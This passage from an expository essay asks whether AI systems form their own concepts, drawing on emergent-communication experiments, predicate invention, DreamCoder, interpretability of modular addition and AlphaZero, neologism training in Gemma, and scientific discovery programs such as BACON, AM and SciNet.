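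The researchers then allowed three question symbols, enough for one per attribute, and 12 answer symbols, enough for one per value. A person would probably use these as words for "colour", "blue" and so on. The agents instead used the first question to indicate a pair of attributes. The answerer then used its two symbols together to encode the combination of values, so neither symbol had a fixed meaning of its own.

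A readable code appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Each question symbol then stood for one attribute, and in reply to the question about colour, "1" always meant blue. Success on unseen objects rose to 74.4%. But these restrictions left little room for any other code. With two answers and four possible symbols for each, the answerer could send only 16 different messages, exactly the number of combinations of two attributes with four values each in the researchers' own table of features.

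Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, describe agents that developed a readable code while moving around a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and could utter one of 20 symbols at every step. The agents developed symbols for going and looking, for each landmark's colour and for each agent. The symbol for going usually came first, because the listener could start moving toward the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it.

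The agents needed a good deal of help to do this. They all ran copies of the same network, and they earned extra reward for guessing one another's goals and for using symbols that were already common. The researchers also calculated through the simulated physics how each weight would affect the reward, instead of using the trial-and-error formula above. Most importantly, they had built every goal out of an action, a place and an agent, and the symbols came to stand for these three things.

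The agents had to take one step on their own, which was to discover that a landmark's colour would identify it to a partner. A goal gave the landmark's position but not its colour, and each agent saw the plane from its own randomly rotated viewpoint, so "the one at the top" would not have helped a partner find it. The agents also had other ways to solve the problem. When the researchers switched off the symbols but let the agents see where others were looking, the agents pointed with their gaze.

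In 2021, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman had agents communicate about categories rather than single pictures. The sender saw examples of a category, such as red triangles, and the receiver had to sort other objects by whether they belonged to it. Describing a quirk of one picture doesn't help in this game, and the resulting codes were more systematic and easier to interpret. This directly addresses the problem that the noise test exposed, but the experimenters still chose the categories, and the agents' reward depended on whether they had found them.

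The codes also differ from human languages in ways that reflect the reward. People tend to use short words for common things. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* that networks did the opposite and gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Long messages seem to be easier for the receiver to tell apart, and the sender was not penalized for length. *LazImpa* (2020) reports that an efficient code does develop when the speaker is penalized for long messages ("lazy") and the listener has an incentive to guess early ("impatient"). But the agents fail to develop one if the penalty comes too early in training.

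### Measuring a code

Researchers usually measure how compositional a code is by its topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two meanings are and how different their messages are. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used it to measure the structure of their models' languages. For example, the two codes below describe four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The distance between two objects is the number of features that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of letters that differ. In the first code, each message has one letter for colour and one for shape. The second calls the red circle *aa*, the red square *bb*, the blue circle *ab* and the blue square *ba*.

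| Pair of objects | Features that differ | Letters that differ, first code | Letters that differ, second code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first code's distances match those between the objects exactly, so it scores 1. Every column averages 4/3. For the second code, multiplying the object distance's deviation from this average by the code distance's deviation for each pair, then adding the products, gives −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Researchers often correlate ranks instead of distances, but the scores are the same here.

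The second code is orderly despite its low score. Its first letter gives the shape, *a* for circles and *b* for squares. Its second letter is *a* for the red circle and the blue square, and *b* for the other two. English has no word for that grouping, but the same code would score 1 if we described the objects by shape and this grouping instead of by shape and colour. There are 24 ways to give each of the four objects its own two-letter word. Eight score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, but each of those 16 would score 1 with another choice of two features. Topographic similarity therefore measures how well a code fits the experimenter's concepts, and agents that invented a different way of dividing the objects would get a low score.

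The score is also an unreliable guide to how well agents generalise. In 2020, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that networks trained on enough combinations of features could communicate about new combinations whether or not their code was very compositional. But compositional codes were easier for new networks to learn. In a larger 2022 study, they found that topographic similarity did not track how well agents generalised with natural photographs.

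Conversely, a code can have parts that are meaningful to an observer even if the agents using it have no separate concept of, say, red. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that standard learners in signalling games coordinate successfully but do not retain the information carried by the parts of a message. Suppose a receiver has learned four two-letter messages as wholes, where one letter gives the colour and the other the shape. The sender then starts using a new letter for circles. A receiver who understood the parts would still know the colour, but this receiver has to learn the message from scratch. The paper also constructs agents that do retain the information in each part.

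Agents can even seem to communicate when they don't. Ryan Lowe and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simple games in which each agent chose an action and could send messages to the other. The messages predicted the sender's next action, so the sender seemed to be announcing it, but they had no effect on the other agent. Such a correlation can easily arise because the same network produces both the message and the action. To show that agents communicate, researchers need to change or remove the messages and see whether the receiver behaves differently.

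### Agents that start with human words

Because invented codes are hard to interpret, many researchers now give agents some human language. Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried this by making their sender alternate between playing the game and learning the conventional names of 100 kinds of object. When they tested it on photographs that mostly showed other things, people who saw the sender's word picked the right picture 68% of the time. The sender used "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people who saw that word chose correctly. The sender had applied an existing word to something related, as people also do, but it had not formed a concept of the sea.

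In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) compared agents that invented their own messages with agents that learned a small language written by the researchers. In a hunting game, for example, a program described what each agent saw by stating whether the prey was to the north, south, east or west, or in the centre. The agents that learned the researchers' language did better on several tasks and worked better with new partners. The researchers had designed the language to describe only what mattered for the task, so it gave these agents information that the others had to learn from rewards.

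*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviews 29 publications on communication between learning agents and finds no method that is best for every problem. Much of the recent work it describes concerns which agents should exchange messages and how to reduce the computation required. This focus makes sense for engineers who want teams of agents to perform well, but it offers little evidence about whether the messages express anything new.

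Language models start with a human vocabulary. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game, in which two agents at a time chose a name from a fixed list and scored points if they matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, but whole groups settled on one name. They settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them. The shared names are conventions in Lewis's sense, and nobody imposed them. But the names didn't stand for anything, so the experiment has no direct bearing on whether agents invent concepts.

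In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' study, pairs of Llama 3 models had to change a code, not just choose one. They picked the right item about 70% of the time in the first round and about 75% in the last, a difference too small to rule out chance. Pairs with more structured languages also labelled unseen combinations more systematically, with a correlation of 0.735. This seems to conflict with what Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020, but they tested whether a partner could work out the meaning of a new message. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' score for new labels compares distances between words with distances between meanings, much as topographic similarity does, so a language that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other.

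### Distinctions that nobody listed

Colour is a better test of whether agents can form their own categories, because colour is continuous and human languages divide it in different places. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) mentions an early case study in which simulated agents developed colour categories and names for them. In experiments of this kind by Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme (2005), an agent saw several colour samples and had to find a category that covered one but none of the others. If it had no such category, it created one around the sample or adjusted an old one. Agents that only practised telling colours apart ended up with different categories from one another. When they also had to name colours for one another and adjusted their categories according to whether they succeeded, the categories converged.

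In a similar experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues in 2021, neural networks developed colour vocabularies that balanced simplicity against accuracy about as well as human languages do. When the researchers let the networks send continuous values instead of separate symbols, the codes became more complex and eventually less efficient. So the restriction to separate symbols seems to be partly why agents form efficient categories.

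Nobody told these agents where one colour should end and the next begin, so they invented more than agents that develop symbols for "red" and "square" in a world where the designers had already separated colour from shape. Their categories are comparable to the seven directions that one group of Dutch speakers settled on in Raviv and colleagues' study. But the agents still received each colour as a position in a space that scientists had worked out. Similarly, *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* notes that agents in studies with pictures usually rely on a fixed vision network. Such agents can group the network's outputs in new ways, but they can't learn to see anything it leaves out.

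*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) left more for the agents to work out. Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid, and each saw only its own cell and the eight around it. In one game, the grid contained two items with different scores. Each agent could see only one of the scores, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same time. At every step, each agent sent one of four messages. Trained pairs succeeded in 98.7% of games, including games with scores that had not appeared in training.

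When the researchers paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%, because each agent had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. The two agents therefore had different codes for much the same distinctions, which shows that inventing a code can be quite separate from inventing a concept. When three agents trained together, success with a copy was 94.4%.

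The messages did affect the receiver. In games where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could guess which was better, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for agents trained without them. Lowe and colleagues' warning makes this kind of check necessary.

In the second game, two items appeared at different moments, and the agents had to pick them up in order of appearance. The agents could not move for the first six steps and could exchange messages only when in neighbouring cells, so they had to communicate about past events. In groups of three, agents succeeded in 97.5% of games with one another. A simple statistical classifier given only the messages could estimate, with better than chance accuracy, when and where an item had appeared.

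This result goes further than most because the designers had not supplied time as a feature. Each agent received only information about its surroundings, its position and its partner's last message. To tell how long ago an item had appeared, the agent had to keep track of time in its memory. But the designers provided that memory and a reward for getting the order right. The classifier's success doesn't show that any message had a stable meaning such as "earlier", or that the agents could have used the distinction for another task. At best, the agents formed an abstraction that was new to them but that every human language already expresses.

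None of these experiments could easily have produced a change of framework. The designers fixed in advance what the agents could observe and what counted as success, so the agents had no way to discover that a question was badly posed. Skyrms suggests that signalling games can themselves evolve, and models players who invent new signals when they have too few, but a new signal for a state already in the game adds a word without adding a concept.

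## Can a single system form and name its own abstractions?

Agents in a signalling game need symbols to communicate with their partners. A system that works alone can also benefit from inventing a symbol, because naming something it keeps rebuilding makes its solutions shorter and easier to find. In programs that work with explicit rules, each invented concept is a readable line of code. Neural networks may form concepts too, but researchers have to look for them among millions of numbers, and it is not always clear what would count as a concept.

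### Inventing a missing relation

In inductive logic programming, a program learns logical rules from examples. The user supplies background knowledge, such as who is whose parent, along with true and false examples of a new relation. The program searches for rules that imply all the true examples and none of the false ones. Logicians call a relation like "parent" a predicate. In predicate invention, the program introduces a predicate that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge.

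Suppose a system knows the relation "parent" and has to learn "great-great-grandparent" from a few pairs of people. One rule with four steps would be enough: A is a parent of B, B of C, C of D, and D of E. But many systems accept only rules of certain shapes, which the user provides. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) gives the example of a chain, in which A is related to B if A is related to some C and C is related to B. A system limited to chains can take only two steps per rule, so it has to invent a helper relation:

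*inv*(A, B) if *parent*(A, C) and *parent*(C, B)

*great-great-grandparent*(A, B) if *inv*(A, C) and *inv*(C, B)

We would call *inv* "grandparent", but the system had no such word and saw no examples labelled as grandparents. Like the five-symbol mind, it got around its limit by naming a group and reusing the name.

In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call an invention necessary if the system can't represent any solution without it, and useful if it leads to a better solution, meaning one with fewer literals. Each mention of a relation counts as one literal. Inventing "grandparent" is necessary for a system limited to chains, but it isn't useful for a system that accepts longer rules, because the single rule has five literals and the two short rules have six.

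In their example, a system knows "mother" and "father" and has to learn "grandparent". Without invention, it needs a separate rule for a mother's mother, a mother's father and so on, for a total of four rules and 12 literals. If it invents the relation "parent", which holds when A is B's mother or father, it needs only three rules and seven literals.

Cropper and Morel's program, POPPI, proposes a set of rules, tests it and uses any failure to narrow the search. If the rules imply a false example, every more general version would too, so POPPI rules those out. If the rules miss a true example, it rules out the more specific versions. It also works out how many things an invented relation should connect and of what types. Some earlier systems needed the user to specify this in advance, which, as Cropper and Morel remark, "rather defeats the point". *Theory reconstruction* (2016) notes that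 other methods, which looked for similarities or differences between formulas, tended to produce many useless predicates.

### When is a new concept worth its cost?

To avoid useless concepts, a system can keep a new one only if it reduces the total description length. Suppose that a fragment of code has *s* symbols and appears *n* times. Written out in full each time, it takes *ns* symbols. If the system instead defines it once as a library function and calls it by name at a cost of *c* symbols, it needs *s* + *nc*. The saving is

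*ns* − (*s* + *nc*) = *n*(*s* − *c*) − *s*.

Replacing a ten-symbol fragment that appears five times with calls to a function saves seven symbols per use if each call takes three. Subtracting the ten symbols of the definition leaves a saving of 5 × 7 − 10 = 25 symbols, half of the original 50. A function used twice would save four symbols, and one used only once would add three. Similarly, defining the invented relation "grandparent" takes three literals, and each use replaces two literals with one, so it starts to save space at the fourth use. A rule about ancestors eight generations back would use it four times.

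Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system around this idea. DreamCoder learned to write programs from small sets of examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. It repeated three steps:

1. Solving: it tried programs in order of how likely a neural network considered them, and kept those that reproduced the examples.
2. Compressing: it rewrote its solutions in equivalent forms, looked for fragments they shared, and added a fragment to its library if this shortened the library and the solutions taken together.
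3. Training: it generated random programs from the new library, turned them into practice problems, and trained the network on solutions to these and to earlier problems.

The rewriting matters because programs based on the same idea can look different. In one case, one DreamCoder program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number. After rewriting, both contained an operation that applies some function to each item, which programmers call *map*. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs, so the researchers developed a compact way to represent and search them all together.

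DreamCoder learned to sort by building concepts on top of one another. It started with general list operations and first learned to filter a list, keeping only the items that meet a condition. It used filtering to find the largest number, then used that concept to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the *n*th largest number for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution needed five function calls and took less than ten minutes to find. The same program written in the original operations has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

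The effort of such a search grows roughly as the number of plausible functions at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. With ten choices at each of 32 steps, there are 10³² possible programs. A library of 30 functions offers more choices at each step, but a program with five calls then has only about 24 million possible forms. So a good library can reduce the search by far more than it shortens the program. The sorting program was in DreamCoder's hypothesis space from the start, but DreamCoder could find it in practice only after learning the new concepts.

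In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder list operations, arithmetic and numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of them. It also defined the basic operations on vectors and a general inverse-square form, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The inverse-square form was new to DreamCoder, but the researchers had already chosen which quantities to list, help that Newton did not have. They had also picked laws that physicists express in a shared vocabulary.

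DreamCoder also solved 20 introductory programming problems starting from only a handful of operations in the 1959 programming language Lisp, and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit for working with lists. This took about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors. Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI.

Later systems replaced much of the search with a language model. In 2023, Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced LILO, in which a language model helps write programs and a separate algorithm compresses them. The language model then gives each new function a name and a short description. The names improved performance because they indicated what each function was for, which helped the model use it. Voyager, another 2023 system, used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft and saved working programs as reusable skills,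 without checking whether they made other programs shorter. Such systems are more practical than DreamCoder, but their libraries are weaker evidence of invention because the language model's training data include most public code, which already contains common functions such as filtering a list.

*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applied DreamCoder's compression rule to events that change the state of the world. The method rediscovered event types like those that the AI researcher Roger Schank had devised by hand in the 1970s, such as the transfer of a possession.

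### What the rule misses

By the description-length rule, a good concept takes many symbols to define but few to name, and it comes up often. This is a practical version of Schmidhuber's view that discovery is compression. It also gives a learner a reason to choose between two equally short definitions. For example, the first section gave two rules for pairs of counting numbers, and only the one that produces negative numbers would keep turning up in solutions to problems about debts.

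However, the rule only counts uses in problems the system has already solved. A concept that would make the next hundred problems easy has no value yet if no current solution contains it. The key idea in a single important proof also has no value by this measure, because it appears only once. Whoever chooses the problems therefore strongly influences which concepts the system keeps. If half of DreamCoder's list problems had been about prime numbers, it would presumably have ended up with a different library.

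The rule is even less suited to finding changes of framework. It compares libraries by how short their solutions to a fixed set of problems are, so a concept does not score better for showing that one of those problems is misconceived. If the set had included the question of why bodies attract one another, Newton's theory would have been scored as failing to solve it.

### Finding a concept inside a neural network

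When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat such a list, *z*, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The network has no library of named functions, but researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, given by another list of numbers, *v*. They measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results to get *v* · *z*.

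If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can collect inputs with and without it and look for a direction in the system's activations that separates the two groups. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a chess program that Google DeepMind had trained only on games against itself, and found many human chess concepts. Since the rules of chess don't mention ideas such as king safety, AlphaZero had formed something like these concepts on its own.

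This method can find only concepts that the researchers know how to label. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may contain the human concepts in a form that the test can't detect.

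### Addition as rotation

The clearest example of a network developing its own method comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gave 7. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

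At first the network memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the new ones right. Nanda and colleagues worked out how by examining its weights and activations. The network had placed the numbers around a circle and learned to add them by combining rotations. On a clock face, for example, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

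More precisely, the network represented each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combined two numbers using a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar identity holds for the sine. From these, the network gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 only if *c* is correct. If *k* is 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so a single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. The networks therefore used several values of *k* at once, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, while a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

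Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the network's calculation and checking how its answers changed. They also found that the improvement was less sudden than it looked, because the rotation method had been developing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Later training removed those memorised answers.

The sums in the network's training data have a circular structure, but the data contained no circles, sines or cosines, and no symbol for that structure. The network's design and initial weights also shaped the result. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a lottery, in which some values of *k* start with an advantage in the random initial weights and win out. Other training settings can lead a network to a different method. The rotation method was new to the network, though mathematicians have known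 these identities for centuries.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction *v* that satisfied

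*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations for the preferred and the rejected moves. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. The idea was that AlphaZero prefers the better sequence because it contains more of some concept. When the better sequence avoided something instead, they reversed the inequality.

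The researchers filtered these candidates in two stages, first testing whether each one could be taught. They collected other positions that fitted the candidate's direction and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For useful concepts, the student improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

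The second stage removed concepts that already appeared in human play. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They kept a candidate only if it could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. The test is objective, but it compares games rather than what people know, and grandmasters might understand an idea that they rarely get the chance to use.

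Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
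| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' overall score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The student network experiment included a comparison with random positions to rule out this kind of general improvement, but the grandmaster experiment did not. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the concepts can be taught to another version of AlphaZero than that the grandmasters learned them.

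The concepts are also hard to define. In one puzzle, White attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, retreats, and later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn has moved. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as exploiting weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the two puzzles share. Chess players knew each element but not the combination. If a single idea underlies both puzzles, AlphaZero had a new abstraction; otherwise, the method may have grouped several recombinations of familiar ideas.

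### New words for what models represent

A concept that is hard to describe may need a word of its own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so calling a machine's concept by a familiar name is misleading. When researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews, for example, they tend to call it "sentiment" and overlook how it differs from the human concept. Describing the machine's concept in ordinary words is not enough, they argue, because a long description is awkward to combine with other ideas, just as someone without the word "house" would struggle to talk about houseboats.

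Researchers have added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. The training data pair each request containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one, and the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. One such word made Google's Gemma model give more varied answers. For example, when asked to guess a number from one to nine, Gemma normally favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, but its guesses became much more varied when the prompt included the new word.

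That word taught the model a human concept. To name one of the model's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, here called "good-M", on the difference between those it scored highest and lowest. Responses to requests for an "extremely good-M" answer averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good-M, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The training had never used the word with "not", so Gemma could combine it with words it already knew. But the researchers had decided in advance what the word should capture, so the experiment named Gemma's standard of quality without uncovering an unsuspected concept.

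In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack", which struck the researchers as unrelated but turned out to affect Gemma in a similar way. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites such results as evidence that language models can work with new concepts as well as new symbols. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from "lack", because a single-sentence answer is a familiar idea and only Gemma's association of it with that word was strange.

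In these experiments, people decided when a new word was needed. Models can coin words themselves, but this doesn't require a new concept either. *KoAGE* (2026) gave language models the materials from which Korean speakers had formed recent words, so the concepts being named already existed. The models rarely produced the same word, but in 82% of cases they formed one in the same way as people had.

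In inductive logic programming, a program may form a useful relation but give it a meaningless name such as *inv*, which makes it hard for people to understand or reuse. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to suggest better names. The grandparent relation is easy to name because English already has a word for it. If people had never considered a relation, a model might name it with the nearest familiar word, which would hide what was new about it.

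### When is an internal feature a concept?

Reading something from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network has a concept of it, because the network might never use that information. Lowe and colleagues' warning about messages between agents applies here too. Nanda and colleagues addressed this problem by removing parts of the addition network's calculation.

Even a feature that affects behaviour may be tied to a single job, like the boundary that English speakers hear between "r" and "l". The addition network uses its circle for all 12,769 possible sums but cannot apply it to other cycles, such as the days of the week. The circle groups cases together, so we could call it a concept in a minimal sense. DreamCoder's function for finding the largest number is more clearly a concept, because the system used it to build other concepts and to solve problems of a different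 kind. AlphaZero's concepts fall in between, since they apply to many positions and another network can learn them, but only within chess.

Requiring a system to explain its concepts would be too strict. The Nicaraguan homesigners understood more about number than they could communicate, and grandmasters can recognise a good move before they can say why it is good. An explanation may also be of little use to anyone else. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its new word. This was accurate in that Gemma itself responded to it, but no human reader would have guessed that it meant a single sentence.

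## What new concepts have automated discovery systems produced in science?

Scientific concepts such as mass and energy are useful because they apply to experiments that look quite different. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that search measurements for such concepts. Scientists already had most of the concepts these programs found, so we need to ask how much of each concept the designers supplied.

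### BACON's hidden properties

BACON, a series of programs by Pat Langley and colleagues, looked for laws in tables of numbers. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a few simple rules that detect constancies and trends. If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity stays constant, the program proposes a law.

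Suppose three planets are at distances *D* of 1, 4 and 9 from the sun and take times *P* of 1, 8 and 27 to go around it. *D* and *P* rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*, which is 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*, which is 1, 2 and 3. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two terms and gets *D*³/*P*². The result is 1 for all three planets, and this constant ratio is Kepler's third law.

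Some laws involve quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a program can measure only electric current, and it has labels for three batteries and three wires but no numbers describing them.

| Current | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Battery C | 6 | 9 | 15 |

BACON looks for trends between numbers, so it can't relate current directly to labels such as "wire X" and "battery A". Later versions handled labels by postulating a hidden property, in this case a number for each wire. The program uses the currents from battery A as these numbers, so X has 2, Y has 3 and Z has 5. Dividing battery A's currents by the wires' numbers therefore gives 1 every time. But the same division gives 2 for every wire with battery B and 3 for every wire with battery C, which the definition did not guarantee. The program can now give each battery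 a number too. The current is always the wire's number, which we would call its conductance, times the battery's number, which we would call its voltage.

BACON used the same method to define mass and specific heat, which measures how much heat a substance needs to warm up. In *BACON.5*, Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981) report that the program rediscovered the conservation of momentum and Joseph Black's law of specific heat. Mass and specific heat are new abstractions, since BACON's data contained no column for these hidden properties. But people had chosen what to measure, and in the Kepler example they had even supplied the planets' distances from the sun, which are natural quantities to use only after Copernicus.

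### AM, prime numbers and Lisp

Douglas Lenat's program AM explored mathematics without any measurements. It defined new objects and operations, gathered data about them and conjectured how they were connected (Lenat, 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). It started with concepts such as sets and lists but no concept of number, and used a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next.

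AM had a definition of when two lists are equal: their first items must be equal, and so must the lists that remain after removing those items. One way to generalise a definition is to drop part of it. Without the comparison of first items, this definition only requires that the two lists run out at the same time, which means they have the same length. Lists of the same length can then stand for a number.

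AM went on to multiplication and to the divisors of a number. One of its heuristics was to look at extreme cases, so it collected numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way.

Lenat at first credited the heuristics with this success. AM eventually ran out of good ideas, apparently because it could not invent new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so Lenat built a successor, EURISKO, to invent heuristics too. But in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) explained AM's success differently. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists and functions. Elementary mathematics is very compact in Lisp, so a small change to one meaningful definition often produced another, as with equality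 and length.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat had already described this feature of AM's language as fortuitous. Heuristics are much longer than mathematical definitions when written in Lisp, and small changes usually turn them into nonsense. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich pointed out that EURISKO's representation needed a good deal of work before the program could change heuristics usefully. Haase (1987) similarly concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close connection between the form of its expressions and their meaning.

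Nobody had put prime numbers into AM, so the concept was new to it. But because AM's concepts were written in Lisp, it could get to numbers by deleting one part of a definition it started with. Dietterich complained that nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why AM succeeded and failed. An obvious experiment would have been to rewrite AM's concepts in a less convenient language.

### A network that found Sun-centred angles

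Designers of neural networks make choices comparable to choosing a language in which concepts are short formulas, although the networks don't need such a language. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called SciNet. Its first part compresses observations into a few numbers, and its second part answers questions about the observations using only those numbers. In one test, SciNet was given observations of a swinging pendulum slowing down and could use up to three numbers. It used one for the strength of the restoring force and one for the damping, and left the third almost constant.

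In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. Its training data came from 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime. The main constraint was that each number SciNet stored could change only by a fixed amount from one week to the next. SciNet did not have to compress its input, because it could store two numbers, as many as it received.

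Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars but sometimes turns back, so its apparent position doesn't change by a fixed amount each week. In the simulation, the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun did change by a fixed amount, because both planets moved in circles at constant speed. After training, SciNet's predictions had a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle, and the two numbers it stored were combinations of these two angles. The rule that the stored numbers must change by a fixed amount each week could not separate the angles completely, since a combination such as their sum also grows steadily.

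This set-up supplied most of the answer. The Sun's direction from Earth is always exactly opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun, so the input effectively included one of the two angles, and SciNet had to find only the angle of Mars. The rule about time also suited circular orbits much better than real ones. Mars speeds up and slows down, and its angle can be about 11 degrees ahead of or behind where steady motion would put it. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that many systems have no such simple description, and suggest trying more complicated rules until one works. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) found the Sun-centred angles again, but still assumed that the hidden quantities change uniformly.

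SciNet's two angles also don't show that the Sun is at the centre. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre moves on a large circle around Earth. If both motions are steady, the position on the large circle can match Mars's angle around the Sun, and the position on the small circle can match the Sun's direction from Earth. These are the same two angles, so SciNet's numbers fit a simplified Ptolemaic model as well as a simplified Copernican one. People who already knew about Copernicus interpreted SciNet's useful change of variables as a change of framework.

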